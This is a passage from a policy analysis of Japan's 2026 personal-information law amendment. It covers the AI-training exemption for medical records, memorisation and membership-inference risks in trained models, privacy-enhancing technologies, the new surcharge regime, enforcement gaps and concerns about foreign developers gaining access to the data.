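Leaks are common in Japan. According to 日本時事新聞's *個人情報保護委、安全管理の「手法の例示」に多要素認証など追加へ* (2026), the PPC received 830 reports of leaks through unauthorised access in the first half of October 2026. This is the number of reports, not victims, and it doesn't show how often AI developers lose data. The PPC was also proposing to add multi-factor authentication and a general ban on reusing passwords to its examples of good security, which suggests that some organisations still lack basic protections.

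Uga says that personal information is hard to erase completely once it has leaked online. A patient also can't replace a leaked diagnosis the way they could a stolen credit card. The medical federation Min-iren (2026), in a statement issued three days after the bill passed, says that genetic data can also affect a patient's family. A leak could therefore expose relatives who have never visited the hospital.

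The law doesn't require anyone to check a recipient's security before the transfer. 日本医学会連合's *２０２６年 個人情報保護法改正案「統計・AI 例外（第 30 条の 2 第 5 項）」を懸念する意見書* (2026), a joint letter to the PPC from Japan's federation of medical societies and its medical informatics association, complained that this left hospitals to judge whether a company could keep records safe. It also asked for the law to impose security duties on recipients. The PPC's slides of 1 October 2026 show that the law does put recipients under the APPI's general security duty, which weakens that request. The complaint about prior checks is stronger, because a regional hospital has no particular skill in inspecting an AI company's servers.

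Stolen data is much more damaging if it includes names. A file of chest scans labelled only with random numbers is of little use to a blackmailer, but a list of psychiatric patients' names and addresses could seriously harm the people on it.

### What a trained model can reveal

Expert witnesses told both houses that training a foundation model (a large general model that others adapt to particular tasks) is not a way to anonymise data. In Watanabe's summary of their argument, a model trained on personal information may still count as personal information, because outsiders might recover training data from it or work out whose records were used.

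The government replied that the risk of re-identification or leakage was extremely low. It argued that the exemption requires developers to process the data until they are no longer information about an individual, which goes further than pseudonymisation or anonymisation. PPC rules would also require measures against restoring the original data, and restoring them improperly would already be illegal.

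The government responded to the witnesses' account of what training does by describing what the law requires. A model that reveals a patient's history doesn't meet the definition of statistics, so models that do meet it are low-risk almost by definition. That doesn't help a hospital predict whether a company's model will meet it. The government also accepted that a link to an individual might remain despite reasonable precautions, which makes its response seem too confident.

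Researchers have tested how much of their training data medical models memorise. *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs* (2026), a paper on programs that generate artificial health records, uses a standard definition of memorisation from work on language models. The tester gives the model the beginning of a passage from its training data and has it generate the most likely continuation. If the output matches the original continuation exactly, the passage counts as extractable. For a patient's record, the beginning might be ten years of visits and test results, and the continuation might be the diagnosis that followed.

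A model can produce an exact match to someone's record without having memorised it. For example, a model that has learned which drug doctors usually prescribe for diabetes may correctly complete the record of a patient whose data it wasn't trained on. Auditors therefore sometimes plant random sequences in the training data. Nothing else in the data predicts these sequences, so a model that reproduces one must have memorised it.

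*Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) compared Llama 2 with Meditron 7B, a version of Llama 2 trained further on medical text. The researchers gave each model 50 tokens of a clinical guideline and looked for runs of 30 tokens in its answer that matched the guideline word for word. The match rate was 10.48% for Meditron and 1.23% for Llama 2. Most of the copying came within the first 100 tokens of the answer. The difference between the models was smaller for biomedical papers.

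Guidelines are public documents that many websites repeat, so we can't use these rates to estimate how often a model would reproduce a patient's notes. But they show that further training on specialised text can increase memorisation more than eightfold. A company adapting a language model to hospital notes would be doing the same kind of training on much more private material.

*Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) distinguished harmful from harmless copying of memorised patient notes. Under some assumptions about what an attacker already knew, the generated notes contained a lot of verbatim text. Much of it was wording common to many patients' notes, such as a standard phrase for a normal examination, which reveals nothing about anyone when repeated.

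However, doctors often copy an earlier note into the next one, so the same private passage can enter the training data several times. Of the memorised passages that were both medically revealing and specific to one patient, 37.5% appeared in more than one of that patient's notes. This suggests that repetition makes models more likely to memorise private passages, though the figure is not the share of patients whose private information leaked. Developers can reduce repetition fairly easily by removing duplicates before training.

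An outsider may also learn about a person without extracting any text, by working out whether that person's record was in the training data. This would reveal the person's diagnosis if the data came only from an HIV clinic, but little more than that the person had once been treated at a general hospital if the data came from all its patients.

*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025), which tested a model trained on health records, similarly argues that detecting that a record was in the data isn't a privacy risk by itself, especially if the records carried no names, because the attacker must already know a good deal about the patient. Detection would be much more worrying if it required far less information or depended on something unique to the patient, such as a rare diagnosis.

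Average accuracy is a poor measure of this risk. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) explains that researchers instead measure how many members of the training data a test can identify while wrongly flagging very few outsiders. Suppose a test correctly flags 10 of the 1,000 patients in the training data and wrongly flags one outsider in 10,000. It misses 99% of the patients, but if someone runs it on those 1,000 patients and 1,000 outsiders, nearly everyone it flags was in the data. On a city of a million people, the same test would raise about 100 false alarms, and a flagged person would probably be an outsider.

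The records that models leak are often outliers, according to the same paper. This is a problem for medical AI, because rare scans are what make it worth pooling data from fifty hospitals, and the patients in those scans are the ones a model is most likely to expose. Developers also cannot rely on ordinary quality checks to rule out this risk. *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders* (2026), a study of models trained on heart recordings, cites evidence that a model can reveal who was in its training data even when standard measures show no overfitting, meaning that the model performs about as well on new data as on the data it was trained on.

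The exemption could cover both a model that takes a scan and returns only a probability of cancer and a language model trained on doctors' raw notes. An "extremely low" risk is plausible for the scan model, because its output contains so little information. It is less convincing for the language model, which can reproduce text it has memorized.

European regulators judge each model separately. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy authorities, adopted an opinion that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous. A developer who calls a model anonymous has to show that the chance of extracting personal data from it, deliberately or by accident, is insignificant, considering all the means someone is reasonably likely to use. The opinion is closer to the witnesses' position than to the government's. In November 2025 the European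 Commission proposed easing a related rule, so that developers could keep leftover sensitive data in a model if removing them would take disproportionate effort, provided they kept the data from being disclosed.

### Technical protections and what they cost

Each of the main protections covers only part of the danger.

| Protection | Helps if raw records leak | Helps if someone probes the model |
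|---|---|---|
| Removing names | Yes, though other details may identify people | Partly |
| Pseudonymisation | Yes, more than removing names alone | Partly |
| Differential privacy in training | No | Yes |
| Federated learning | Yes, since the records stay where they are | No |
| Output filters | No | Partly |

Removing names from scans and tables takes little effort and barely reduces a model's accuracy, because a patient's name doesn't help it find a tumour. Watanabe reports that Matsumoto gave the example of following pancreatic cancer on scans, where he said names were unnecessary, and that he would ask hospitals to delete what they plainly didn't need. The government chose not to make removal compulsory in every case because of the burden of finding names in free text.

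The PPC has since proposed a more exact test in its October draft. A hospital couldn't hand over an item if it poses a high risk to the patient, the project doesn't need it and deleting it isn't technically difficult. The remaining dispute is mainly about who should delete unneeded details from doctors' notes. The government would let the hospital pass the notes on and have the company do it, which is cheaper for the hospital but means the company also receives the names in them. The company could instead supply and pay for software that the hospital runs before the transfer.

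**Pseudonymisation** removes other direct identifiers too and usually replaces them with a code, so that researchers can still follow one patient over several years. The hospital has to keep the key to the codes safe. This method hardly reduces accuracy, but neighbours might still recognise a 94-year-old man from a small village who has a rare disease. Replacing his age with "over 80" and his village with his prefecture would hide him better, but according to one submission in the PPC's summary of opinions, strict anonymisation before training could make both AI models and statistical analysis less accurate.

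**Differential privacy** limits how much any one person's data can change a result. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one includes a particular patient and the other doesn't. A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. The smaller ε is, the harder it is to tell whether the patient was included.

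Suppose a hospital wants to publish how many of its patients have HIV. The true number is 41 with a certain patient and 40 without him, so someone who knew about the other 40 could learn his diagnosis from the exact figure. To prevent this, the hospital can add random noise with an average size of 1/ε. With ε = 1, the published figure is wrong by 1 on average, and an outsider who first thought there was a 50% chance he was in the count could become at most 73% sure. With ε = 0.1, the outsider could become only about 52.5% sure, but the figure is wrong by 10 on average. An error that size would make a count of 40 unreliable but would make no practical difference to a count of 40,000.

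Developers apply the same idea to training by limiting how much each record can change the model's parameters and adding noise to every adjustment. Training then usually takes more computing power and data, and the model becomes less accurate. Accuracy tends to fall most for rare conditions, for the same reason that noise distorts small counts. The guarantee also has to cover all of a person's records together. If a patient has thirty notes and the developer protects each note separately, the model may still learn a sentence that appears in all of them.

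**Federated learning** leaves the records in each hospital. The hospitals train copies of the model on their own computers and send only the changes to its parameters to a central server, which combines them. This avoids creating another store of raw records, which is the most obvious danger of the exemption. But fifty hospitals then need suitable computers, staff to run them and records in compatible formats. The parameter changes can also reveal something about the patients, and the finished model may memorise as much as one that the company trained centrally. Developers therefore often combine federated learning with encryption or differential privacy.

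**Output filters** check a model's answers for personal details and block any they find. They are inexpensive and don't affect the training, though a strict filter may block the answer to a doctor's legitimate question about her own patient. The information also stays in the model's parameters, so if a developer publishes them, anyone who downloads the model can run it without the filter.

Members of parliament and witnesses also discussed synthetic data, which are artificial records with the statistical properties of real ones. These need checking too, because the program that generates them can memorise real patients' records. The government said Japan was technically strong in all these methods and promised that the PPC would study how well they work and how to encourage companies to adopt them, but it didn't make any of them compulsory. Requiring differential privacy in every case would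 be a poor rule, because it could ruin a rare-disease model while adding little to the safety of one that only counts common illnesses.

### The medical objections

The Japan Medical Association objected to the exemption more than a year before the bill reached parliament. In its opinion of 14 March 2025, it said that letting organisations share sensitive records on the basis of a public notice alone was "extremely dangerous", because the recipients could include businesses with a poor understanding of privacy and security. It noted that a doctor treating a patient must confirm the patient's identity and get consent before looking up their earlier records through the national online system. The association couldn't accept that a company should be able to get named records under weaker requirements.

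The government argues that looking for general patterns carries less risk than making decisions about one person. That is a good reason to worry less about misuse by an honest company, but not about theft, because a stolen record is equally harmful however the company meant to use it.

The association isn't against using patients' data for AI. Kimiyuki Nagashima, one of its executive board members, told a government panel in September 2025 that a future system should combine pseudonymisation and strict review with either an opt-out or public notice. He didn't call for each patient's prior consent. He also said that J-MIMO, the association's own operator under the Next-Generation Medical Infrastructure Act, the special law on medical data, had contracts with 94 medical institutions and held the electronic records of about 2.25 million people by August 2025. A committee of doctors, lawyers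 and lay members reviews requests for data. J-MIMO's projects included a private company's work on generative AI and a health-prediction service that trained its AI on anonymised records.

This weakens the case for including medical records in the exemption, because companies could already build some medical AI under stricter rules. But the special law hasn't produced a national database. At the end of July 2025, Japan's three certified operators together held records on at most about 5.1 million people, roughly 4% of the population. A developer working on a rare cancer might reasonably want records on more people.

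Members of parliament who complained that the exemption was looser than the special law called this a reversal, since one would expect the special law to be the easier route for its own field. If companies can get named records directly from a hospital with no outside review, some will stop applying to the certified operators, whose safeguards would then protect fewer patients. The operators could also lose customers. Nagashima sits on the board of one operator, J-MIMO, and Tomohiro Kuroda, a professor at Kyoto University Hospital and one of the exemption's best-known critics, listed a directorship of another, LDI, in his slides of March 2025. These interests are a reason to examine their arguments carefully, but the question of who checks a recipient's security is still a good one, and the medical societies made similar arguments.

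Kuroda told the upper house committee on 19 June that developing new treatments doesn't require patients' names. According to Shimbun Akahata's editorial, he warned that allowing data to be transferred with names attached would make patients and hospitals distrustful, slow the use of medical data and leave Japan behind other countries in AI. On Kuroda's view, the bill would bring about the outcome that Matsumoto, the minister, feared.

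There is some evidence for his prediction. Nagashima told the panel that public distrust over wrongly linked insurance records had done more than anything else to slow the spread of Japan's digital health insurance card. The medical societies' letter cites Australia's My Health Record in 2019 and Britain's National Health Service in 2021 as cases where the public lost trust in a data programme because it was rushed. Those schemes involved large, well-known public systems, though, and a notice on one hospital's website may attract no attention until something goes wrong.

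The medical societies also worried that Japanese researchers could find it harder to work with European data if European authorities decided that Japan's rules were no longer comparable. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives statistical work some exemptions, but still requires organisations to use no more personal data than they need. In their letter, the societies proposed writing the same limit into Japanese law, and noted that hospitals would then naturally pseudonymise what they shared. The bill passed without this change, but the PPC's October draft goes some way towards it.

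A doctor who complies with the exemption may still breach the duty of confidentiality, and doing so can be a crime under Japan's Penal Code. An individual doctor could therefore face legal risk so that a company can train a product.

Parliament may soon return to medical data. A Cabinet Office panel is designing a system to link medical databases and remove identifying details, and the government hopes to submit any necessary bill in 2027. The Japan Federation of Bar Associations (2026) argues in *医療等情報の利活用の在り方に関する意見書* that parliament should first pass a law on patients' rights and a separate data protection law for medicine.

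### Whether consent is worth keeping

A consent requirement protects people only if they understand what they are agreeing to and can realistically refuse. In *AI・機械学習と個人の権利*, the legal scholar Masahiro Kurita of Nagoya University reports the concern that frequent, detailed requests can turn consent into a formality and defeat its purpose of supporting people's autonomy. A submission to the PPC similarly said that nobody had properly examined whether consent under the APPI really protected people.

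Hospitals already use patient records for some purposes without explicit consent. In slides on the reform of data protection law, Kuroda explains that hospitals treat consent as implied when they use records for treatment, let patients opt out of research, and ask for specific consent for most other purposes. A patient who arrives in pain is also not in a good position to consider a form about future AI projects.

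Refusing consent also does little to protect people from a model trained on other people's data. If 100,000 people let a company use their data to train a system that predicts depression from shopping habits, the company can still apply it to a woman who refused. A rule on how companies may use predictions would protect her more than keeping her own record out of the training data. Min-iren's statement lists employment, insurance, education and finance as areas where profiling could lead to unfair treatment.

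The best case for dropping consent relies on other safeguards to replace it. One proposal in the health-data panel's summary of its first five meetings would review each use of patients' data instead of asking for their consent. It would combine published information about projects, a list of forbidden purposes, a strict reviewing body, secure computing environments and heavier penalties. In a secure environment, a company analyses the records on someone else's computers and can take away only the results. The APPI exemption includes the published information and the ban on other purposes, but it has no reviewing body and doesn't require a secure environment. An argument for the full package therefore only partly supports the law parliament passed.

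A patient may have reasons to refuse the use of her data even if it is safe from leaks. She might not want to help a particular company, or might have told her doctor something in confidence. A right to opt out would respect this without requiring hospitals to ask every patient first. Several submissions to the PPC called for this right or a similar one, such as the GDPR's right to object, which applies in some circumstances. One also called for compulsory impact assessments, in which an organisation examines the risks before it starts.

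Experience under the special law suggests that developers would lose very little data if patients could opt out. At J-MIMO, only about 0.1% of patients refuse. If the same share refused in the earlier example of fifty hospitals, about 200 of the 200,000 patients would opt out, and the developer would probably lose none of the 200 cancer scans. If the hospitals instead asked for consent and 40% of patients agreed, the developer would lose about 120 of those scans.

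The refusal rate may be low partly because few patients read the notices, and it could rise sharply after a scandal. If it rose mainly among people with stigmatised illnesses, models would become less reliable for those patients. Opting out also works only before training, because removing one person's influence from a finished model is difficult and may require retraining it. These problems seem manageable for hospital records, because the hospital knows who its patients are and can easily mark a file for exclusion.

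Opt-outs are harder to apply to data from the web, because a developer with billions of pages often can't tell whether a page that mentions a Tanaka is about the Tanaka who objected. Kurita adds that letting people remove information from training data could make models less accurate and help false information spread, for instance if a politician had reports of a scandal removed. An opt-out limited to records that aren't public would avoid this problem.

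The PPC's October slides list requests to stop using, delete or stop sharing data under Article 35 of the APPI. But that article mainly applies when an organisation has broken certain rules, no longer needs the data, has had a serious leak, or is handling the data in a way that is likely to harm the person's rights or legitimate interests. A patient who doesn't want a company to have her scans would have to show that one of these conditions applies, whereas under the special law she would only have to refuse.

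## Penalties, supervision and the rules still to be written

Patients who can't refuse in advance depend on the PPC to catch companies that misuse their records, and on penalties to deter misuse. Under the older rules, as Watanabe explains, a company that stopped when the PPC told it to could keep whatever it had earned until then. The 2026 amendment introduces a surcharge, the APPI's first, to take that money away.

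### How the surcharge works

Four kinds of breach can lead to a surcharge.

| Breach | Example |
|---|---|
| Improper use, such as supplying data to someone likely to break the law with it | Selling a list of elderly people who live alone to suspected fraudsters |
| Obtaining data by deception | Collecting health details through a fake survey |
| Third-party provision without the required consent | Selling a customer list |
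| Breaking the terms of the statistics exemption | Receiving patient records for AI training and selling them on |

The breach must also affect more than 1,000 people and do more than minor harm to their rights. Even then, a company does not have to pay the surcharge if it took due care to prevent the breach. The government told parliament that the standard of care would depend on the company's size, the kind and amount of data it holds, and how it handles that data. Watanabe expects internal reviews, contracts, access controls, staff training and audits to count towards due care. For example, a company that shared 5,000 customers' data because its files wrongly showed that they had agreed would have a good defence if it had checked those files regularly.

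The PPC bases the surcharge on the money or other benefit that the company received for committing the breach or for stopping it. The latter would cover a website that publishes people's debts and charges them for removal. The surcharge is higher for a company that has already had to pay one and lower for a company that reports its own breach.

This works well when a company sells a list, because the list has a price, but less well when a company misuses data itself. If an AI developer received hospital records for training and secretly used them to target patients with advertisements, the PPC would have to estimate how much of the developer's income came from the misuse, which Watanabe expects to be difficult. A hospital that carelessly gave the records away might have no gain for the PPC to take.

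### A pharmacy that breaks the rules three times

Suppose a hypothetical online pharmacy with annual sales of ¥5 billion sells the names, addresses and prescriptions of 20,000 customers to a marketing company for ¥30 million, without the customers' consent or any internal review. The PPC can impose a surcharge of ¥30 million.

The pharmacy then sells the records of 900 customers with HIV for ¥10 million. It pays no surcharge, because the sale affects fewer than 1,001 people. Its earlier surcharge doesn't change this, because a previous offence only increases a surcharge that is already due. A dishonest company might try to divide a large list into batches of 900. The PPC could presumably treat a series of sales as one breach, but the outcome depends largely on how it counts them. If a disease had only 300 known patients in Japan, a company could sell every patient's record without reaching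 the threshold.

Finally, thieves copy the records of 200,000 customers because the pharmacy saved ¥20 million by neglecting its security. Again there is no surcharge, because failing to keep data secure isn't one of the four breaches, so the pharmacy keeps the ¥20 million. In his Business Lawyers interview, Uga calls this unfair to competitors that spent properly on security, since a company could use the savings to undercut them.

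The EU's GDPR caps fines instead of tying them to the profit. The cap for the more serious breaches is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The cap for failures of the security duty is €10 million or 2%, although regulators can sometimes treat weak security as a breach of the GDPR's basic principles, which carries the higher cap. The fixed amounts apply to the pharmacy because 4% of its turnover is only ¥200 million.

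| What the pharmacy did | Surcharge in Japan | Maximum fine under the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Sold 20,000 records for ¥30 million | ¥30 million | €20 million (over ¥3 billion) |
| Sold 900 records for ¥10 million | None | €20 million |
| Lost 200,000 records through poor security | None | At least €10 million |

A European regulator would probably fine a company this small much less than the maximum, because fines must be proportionate. Uga says large companies also often pay far less than the maximum. But he thinks a high maximum still deters them, because they have to plan for the worst case.

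A surcharge equal to the profit is a weak deterrent because companies don't always get caught. If a company gains G from a breach and has a probability p of paying the surcharge, it expects to keep

G − pG = (1 − p)G

which is more than zero unless the PPC catches every offender. With a gain of ¥30 million and a 10% chance of paying, the pharmacy can expect to keep ¥27 million. To make the sale unprofitable on average, the penalty would have to be at least G/p, or ¥300 million.

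This calculation leaves out prosecution, legal costs and lost customers. A well-known hospital group or technology company would probably fear those more than the surcharge. A little-known data broker has less to lose, so the surcharge is weakest against the companies most likely to sell data deliberately.

There is a reasonable argument for keeping the amount low. According to Tuoi Tre News, the 1,000-person threshold reflects businesses' concern that broader penalties would discourage legitimate uses of data. A developer unsure whether its project counts as statistics might abandon it if an honest mistake could cost 4% of turnover. But the due-care defence already protects many honest companies. The argument is also a weak reason to let a company that deliberately sold records keep the proceeds because it sold only 900.

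### Orders, requests and criminal penalties

The pharmacy could still face other consequences for the second sale and the leak. The PPC can order a company to stop breaking the law, and the amendment lets it do so earlier. Previously, it could normally issue an order only if the company had ignored a formal recommendation without good reason and serious harm to people's rights was imminent. Now a risk of serious harm is enough, though the recommendation usually still comes first.

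In an emergency, the PPC can issue an order without first making a recommendation. Uga says it had done this only once in 20 years. The amendment allows emergency orders as soon as the harm is imminent. Uga would have dropped the recommendation step altogether, since personal information can spread online while officials are still writing to the company.

The PPC will also be able to order a company to notify the people affected or publish what happened, so the 900 customers with HIV could at least learn that someone had bought their records.

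If a website operator ignores an order or can't be found, the amendment lets the PPC ask hosting companies, cloud providers and search services to help stop the breach, for example by taking a page down. A hosting company can refuse these requests. Uga thinks they should have been orders, because the service is helping to cause serious harm even if it isn't breaking the law itself.

The maximum criminal penalty for wrongly supplying or stealing personal data doubles, from one year in prison or a fine of ¥500,000 to two years or ¥1 million. (The APPI already allowed fines of up to ¥100 million on companies for supplying a database for wrongful gain.) Prosecutors will also be able to charge someone who acted to harm another person, such as a former employee who leaks customer files out of revenge. Until now they had to show that the person sought wrongful gain.

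A new offence covers getting personal information by deception, violence, threats or interference with the holder's control over it. It carries the same maximum penalty and again requires intent to profit wrongfully or cause harm. Under the older rules, prosecutors generally had to wait until the thief used the data or passed them on.

Uga welcomes these changes but doubts they will have much effect. Police and prosecutors are busy with ordinary crime and seldom pursue breaches of administrative law, which is why reformers had placed their hopes in the surcharge.

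### How the PPC would find out

The PPC has about 240 staff for the whole country, and Uga thinks they can't catch every breach. Under the exemption, they will have to monitor companies' published notices as well as handle leak reports, which already number well over a thousand a month.

The notices will show who claims to be sharing data and why, but a company could describe a cancer project and then let its marketing department search the patients' files. Such misuse leaves little public trace, so the PPC would often depend on a complaint, a whistleblower or an inspection to discover it.

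The government decided against advance review or compulsory outside audits of AI models. It told parliament that no general technique can prove a model has completely erased a person's information, and that it would rely on guidelines and later investigations. The lack of such a technique is a good reason not to make developers prove erasure, but a weaker reason to do without audits, because an auditor could still check where a company stored the records, who opened them and whether it deleted its copies.

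Some planned changes would make detection easier. According to the PPC's slides of 1 October, companies will have to report unlawful provision of personal data to third parties, as they now report leaks. A company that knowingly sold data unlawfully is unlikely to report itself, but the lower surcharge for self-reporting might persuade a company to disclose a problem its own lawyers had found.

The PPC also wants to spend less time on trivial cases. Rijo (2026), in *AI developers in Japan face web disclosures to train on data*, writes that 84% of leak reports concern a single person. Many of these are probably mistakes such as a letter in the wrong envelope. Under the draft, organisations could file their final reports on such cases in batches if an outside body has checked their procedures.

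### What business opposition removed

The PPC had considered letting approved consumer groups sue on behalf of the public to stop unlawful uses of data and to win compensation. The government dropped the idea after businesses objected that it would cause a surge in lawsuits.

Group lawsuits would matter most where each person's loss is small. If each of the pharmacy's 20,000 customers could win ¥5,000, hardly any would hire a lawyer alone, but their combined claims would be worth ¥100 million, more than three times the surcharge. The money would go to the customers rather than to the state, which collects the surcharge.

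Uga considers the fear of too many lawsuits unfounded. Under Japan's existing consumer laws, approved groups bring about five cases a year to stop unlawful conduct and about one a year to win compensation. Businesses also predicted a wave of lawsuits when a 2015 amendment to the APPI let individuals enforce certain requests in court, but the wave never came. These figures weaken his other argument, that private lawsuits could make up for the PPC's lack of staff, since one compensation case a year wouldn't add much enforcement. But companies might behave better if they knew a group could sue.

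Members of parliament criticised the lack of group lawsuits and the narrow surcharge. Shimbun Akahata reports that Daimon pressed the government on both points in the upper house committee on 24 June. The government replied that a country introducing its first data protection surcharge had to make a "small start". It pointed to the review that the law requires every three years after it takes effect, which will consider group lawsuits and the surcharge's size and scope, including whether it should cover security failures. To judge how well the system is working, officials plan to count the notices published under the exemption and the recommendations and orders the PPC issues.

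Improving the rules through reviews could be slow. The PPC began the latest review in November 2023, and the resulting surcharge may not take effect until July 2028. If the next review takes as long, a broader surcharge might not take effect until the early or mid-2030s. The number of notices is also a poor measure of safety, because it mainly reflects how widely the exemption is used.

Events since July have strengthened the case for covering security failures. In October the PPC responded to large-scale leaks with a warning, *「大規模な漏えい等事案を踏まえた対応について（注意喚起）」* (2026). On 13 November the Communist Party asked the government and the PPC to put data protection ahead of data use, with stricter rules for businesses and a help desk for victims. The party cited claims that attackers' use of AI had caused a surge in leaks, according to 日本時事新聞's *共産党、「AI攻撃」で個人情報の保護優先を要求* (2026).

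South Korea has chosen a much tougher approach. Since 11 September 2026 its regulator has been able to fine companies up to 10% of total revenue for serious, repeated leaks, as Choi (2026) reports in *개보위 "예산·인력·점검 투자 입증시 과징금 최대 40% 감경"*. The regulator also plans to cut the base amount of a fine by up to 40% for companies that can document three years of investment in data protection, unless the breach was deliberate or grossly negligent. A similar scheme in Japan could address the business federations' worry that careful companies would be penalised, while still making poor security expensive.

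### When the law takes effect

| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| 17 July 2026 | Provisions that let the government prepare the detailed rules |
| 17 January 2027 | Some provisions on penalties |
| By 16 July 2028, on a date the cabinet will choose | The main part, including the statistics exemption, the surcharge, and the rules for contractors and facial recognition data |

One of the January provisions targets the trade in lists of names. The APPI lets some businesses sell ordinary personal data without people's consent, provided those people can object. A buyer who lies when the seller asks who they are or why they want the data will face a penalty of up to ¥100,000.

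The exemption and the surcharge both take effect with the main part, so developers can't use the exemption before the surcharge is available. The surcharge won't apply to anything a company did before that date.

### The rules still to come

Parliament left much of the exemption's content to the PPC. Its rules will determine which AI development counts as statistics, what the notices must contain and how companies must publish them. Guidelines will then give examples, including some that show when a recipient needs the data it asks for.

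On 31 July the PPC discussed a paper on its next steps that included a roadmap for putting the law into effect, according to Yoshida's *改正個人情報保護法に備える* (2026), a guide for companies' IT departments. In late August it produced the draft overview of what the cabinet orders and rules must settle. Its 1 October paper, the second to set out its thinking in more detail, dealt with the exemption, contractors and leak reports. Rijo notes that this 53-page draft put each proposal to the commissioners as a question and gave no date for the rules to take effect. The PPC left the rules on improper use, enforcement and the guidelines for later meetings, so companies still had no official explanation of what due care means.

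The October slides do show how the PPC might narrow the definition of statistics. An AI project would have to produce a model that no longer corresponds to particular people, and the developer would need arrangements to:

1. prevent use for other purposes
2. prevent unlawful sharing
3. keep the data secure and stop anyone restoring the original records
4. delete data it no longer needs

This would make good organisation part of the test. A developer with a harmless model but no system for deleting old records might fall outside the exemption. The hospital that supplied the records would then have shared them without a valid exception to the consent requirement, a breach that can lead to a surcharge. It would therefore have a reason to check the developer's arrangements, even though nobody certifies them.

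The fourth requirement could cause disputes. A company that has finished training a lung-cancer model may want to keep the scans in case it needs to correct the model or train a better one. If the PPC accepts any possible future version as a reason to keep data, companies could keep patients' records for decades. If the PPC insists on immediate deletion, companies may be unable to investigate dangerous mistakes the model makes later.

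Rijo also describes a proposal for each notice to appear on a public web page that search engines can read.

The PPC included the AI-related parts of the two supplementary resolutions in its October slides. In comparing the resolutions, Watanabe treats them as a preview of the rules, because they became the main place for the safeguards critics wanted after the upper house committee voted to keep sensitive information in the exemption. Besides their requests about the definition and the notices, the committees asked for the following.

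| Subject | Lower house committee, 21 May | Upper house committee, 8 July |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive information in the exemption | Make companies keep it secure and supervise their contractors | Make it a priority for PPC supervision |
| Privacy-enhancing technologies | Consider incentives | Consider incentives, study the technologies and promote their use |
| Profiling | Keep studying whether to regulate it | The same |
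| Surcharge | Publish clear guidelines so that companies aren't too afraid to use data | Publish clear guidelines, and reconsider the amount and the limits on which breaches count |
| Group lawsuits | Keep considering them | The same |
| PPC staff and budget | Increase them | The same |

The upper house committee was generally stricter. It left out the lower house's remark about companies' fear of the surcharge and asked the government to keep the surcharge's limits under review. But neither committee set a deadline or said how many more staff the PPC needs, so the government could meet most of these requests by holding further discussions.

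The government told parliament that it would rely on the existing ban on improper use, and on laws against discrimination in particular fields, to address profiling. The PPC's rules can exclude some profiling projects from the exemption, but parliament would have to pass any general law on profiling.

Companies are getting conflicting advice on how to prepare. Yoshida suggests that they list the contracts and policies they will have to change but wait for the rules before rewriting them. Watanabe thinks they should draw up their own checklists now, using the resolutions and the government's answers in parliament, and correct them later. A company that only might use the exemption can save work by waiting. Watanabe's approach seems safer for a hospital already negotiating with an AI developer, because a contract it signs in 2027 could still govern its patients' records after the main part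 takes effect.

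## Whether Japanese or foreign developers gain more

American and Chinese developers can use the statistics exemption too. The last premise behind Matsumoto's warning, that the gain goes to Japan, therefore depends on who gets the data and who can do the most with them.

### How a foreign developer gets the data

If the Nagoya hospital sends its chest scans to an American laboratory in California, the laboratory needs arrangements that hold it to the same standards as the APPI, according to Watanabe. Under the PPC's existing rules for transfers abroad, these can be a contract with the hospital or certification under an international scheme. The hospital must make sure the laboratory keeps to the arrangements and publish information about them. These requirements are in addition to the notices and written agreement that a Japanese recipient would need.

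When a hospital relies on such arrangements under the ordinary rules, Article 28(3) lets patients ask the hospital how the foreign company protects their data. Watanabe notes that this provision doesn't apply to transfers under the exemption, which requires a published notice instead. Patients who want to know whether their data went abroad have to find that notice.

The laboratory could avoid most of this by having its Japanese subsidiary receive the scans and train the model in Tokyo. The subsidiary generally couldn't pass the scans on to its parent, but it could immediately send the finished model's parameters to California if the model contains no information about individuals. The parent could then benefit from the scans even though they stayed in Japan.

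A foreign developer that crawls Japanese websites can collect publicly available sensitive information without going through a hospital, on the same terms as a Japanese developer, including the public notice. The upper house committee evidently expected foreign companies to do this, because in its resolution it asked the PPC to monitor the notices of businesses "including foreign companies" and to demand reports from them where necessary.

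The transfer rules can also affect Japanese developers, since many rent computing power from foreign cloud companies. The government told parliament that if a developer trains on an overseas cloud and the foreign government might access the data, the developer needs either the informed consent of the people concerned or contracts and supervision that can manage the risk. Few developers would choose consent, since the exemption is meant to spare them from having to get it. Using a data centre in Tokyo doesn't remove the risk if an American company runs it, because the US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets US authorities demand data that American companies hold abroad.

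The government also said that the exemption does not relax the rules on transfers abroad. Apart from the change to Article 28(3), the extra conditions for foreign recipients are indeed not relaxed. But under the exemption, a foreign company that meets those conditions will no longer also need the patients' consent, which was previously required unless another exception applied.

### The "digital colony" objection

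Some members of parliament thought this could bring about the outcome Matsumoto feared. Watanabe reports that members of the Democratic Party for the People, Sanseito and other parties raised the possibility that Japan could become a "digital colony" and that companies linked to foreign intelligence agencies could get access to data. They also asked whether Japan needed its own version of the US Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people who do political work for foreign interests to register with the government.

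The objection is that Japan would trade as colonies once did, exporting raw materials and buying back the finished goods. Japanese hospitals would supply the scans, an American laboratory would train the model, and the hospitals would then pay to use it. The patients would have no say in whether their scans were supplied or how the model was used.

The comparison is imperfect because data don't run out. A hospital that sends its scans to California still has them and can also give them to a company in Osaka. The pattern becomes more worrying if the hospital promises one developer exclusive access, and none of the conditions Watanabe lists for the exemption prohibits that. A rich foreign laboratory could pay more for such a promise than a Japanese start-up.

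Sanseito, a nationalist party, opposed both the APPI bill and the companion bill on government-held data, citing digital sovereignty and economic security. The Centrist Reform Alliance voted against the APPI bill because of the risk to medical privacy but supported the companion bill. Removing medical records from the exemption would not have resolved Sanseito's objection, because a foreign company could still have received other personal data. The Democratic Party for the People shared some of the worries about foreign access but voted for the bill.

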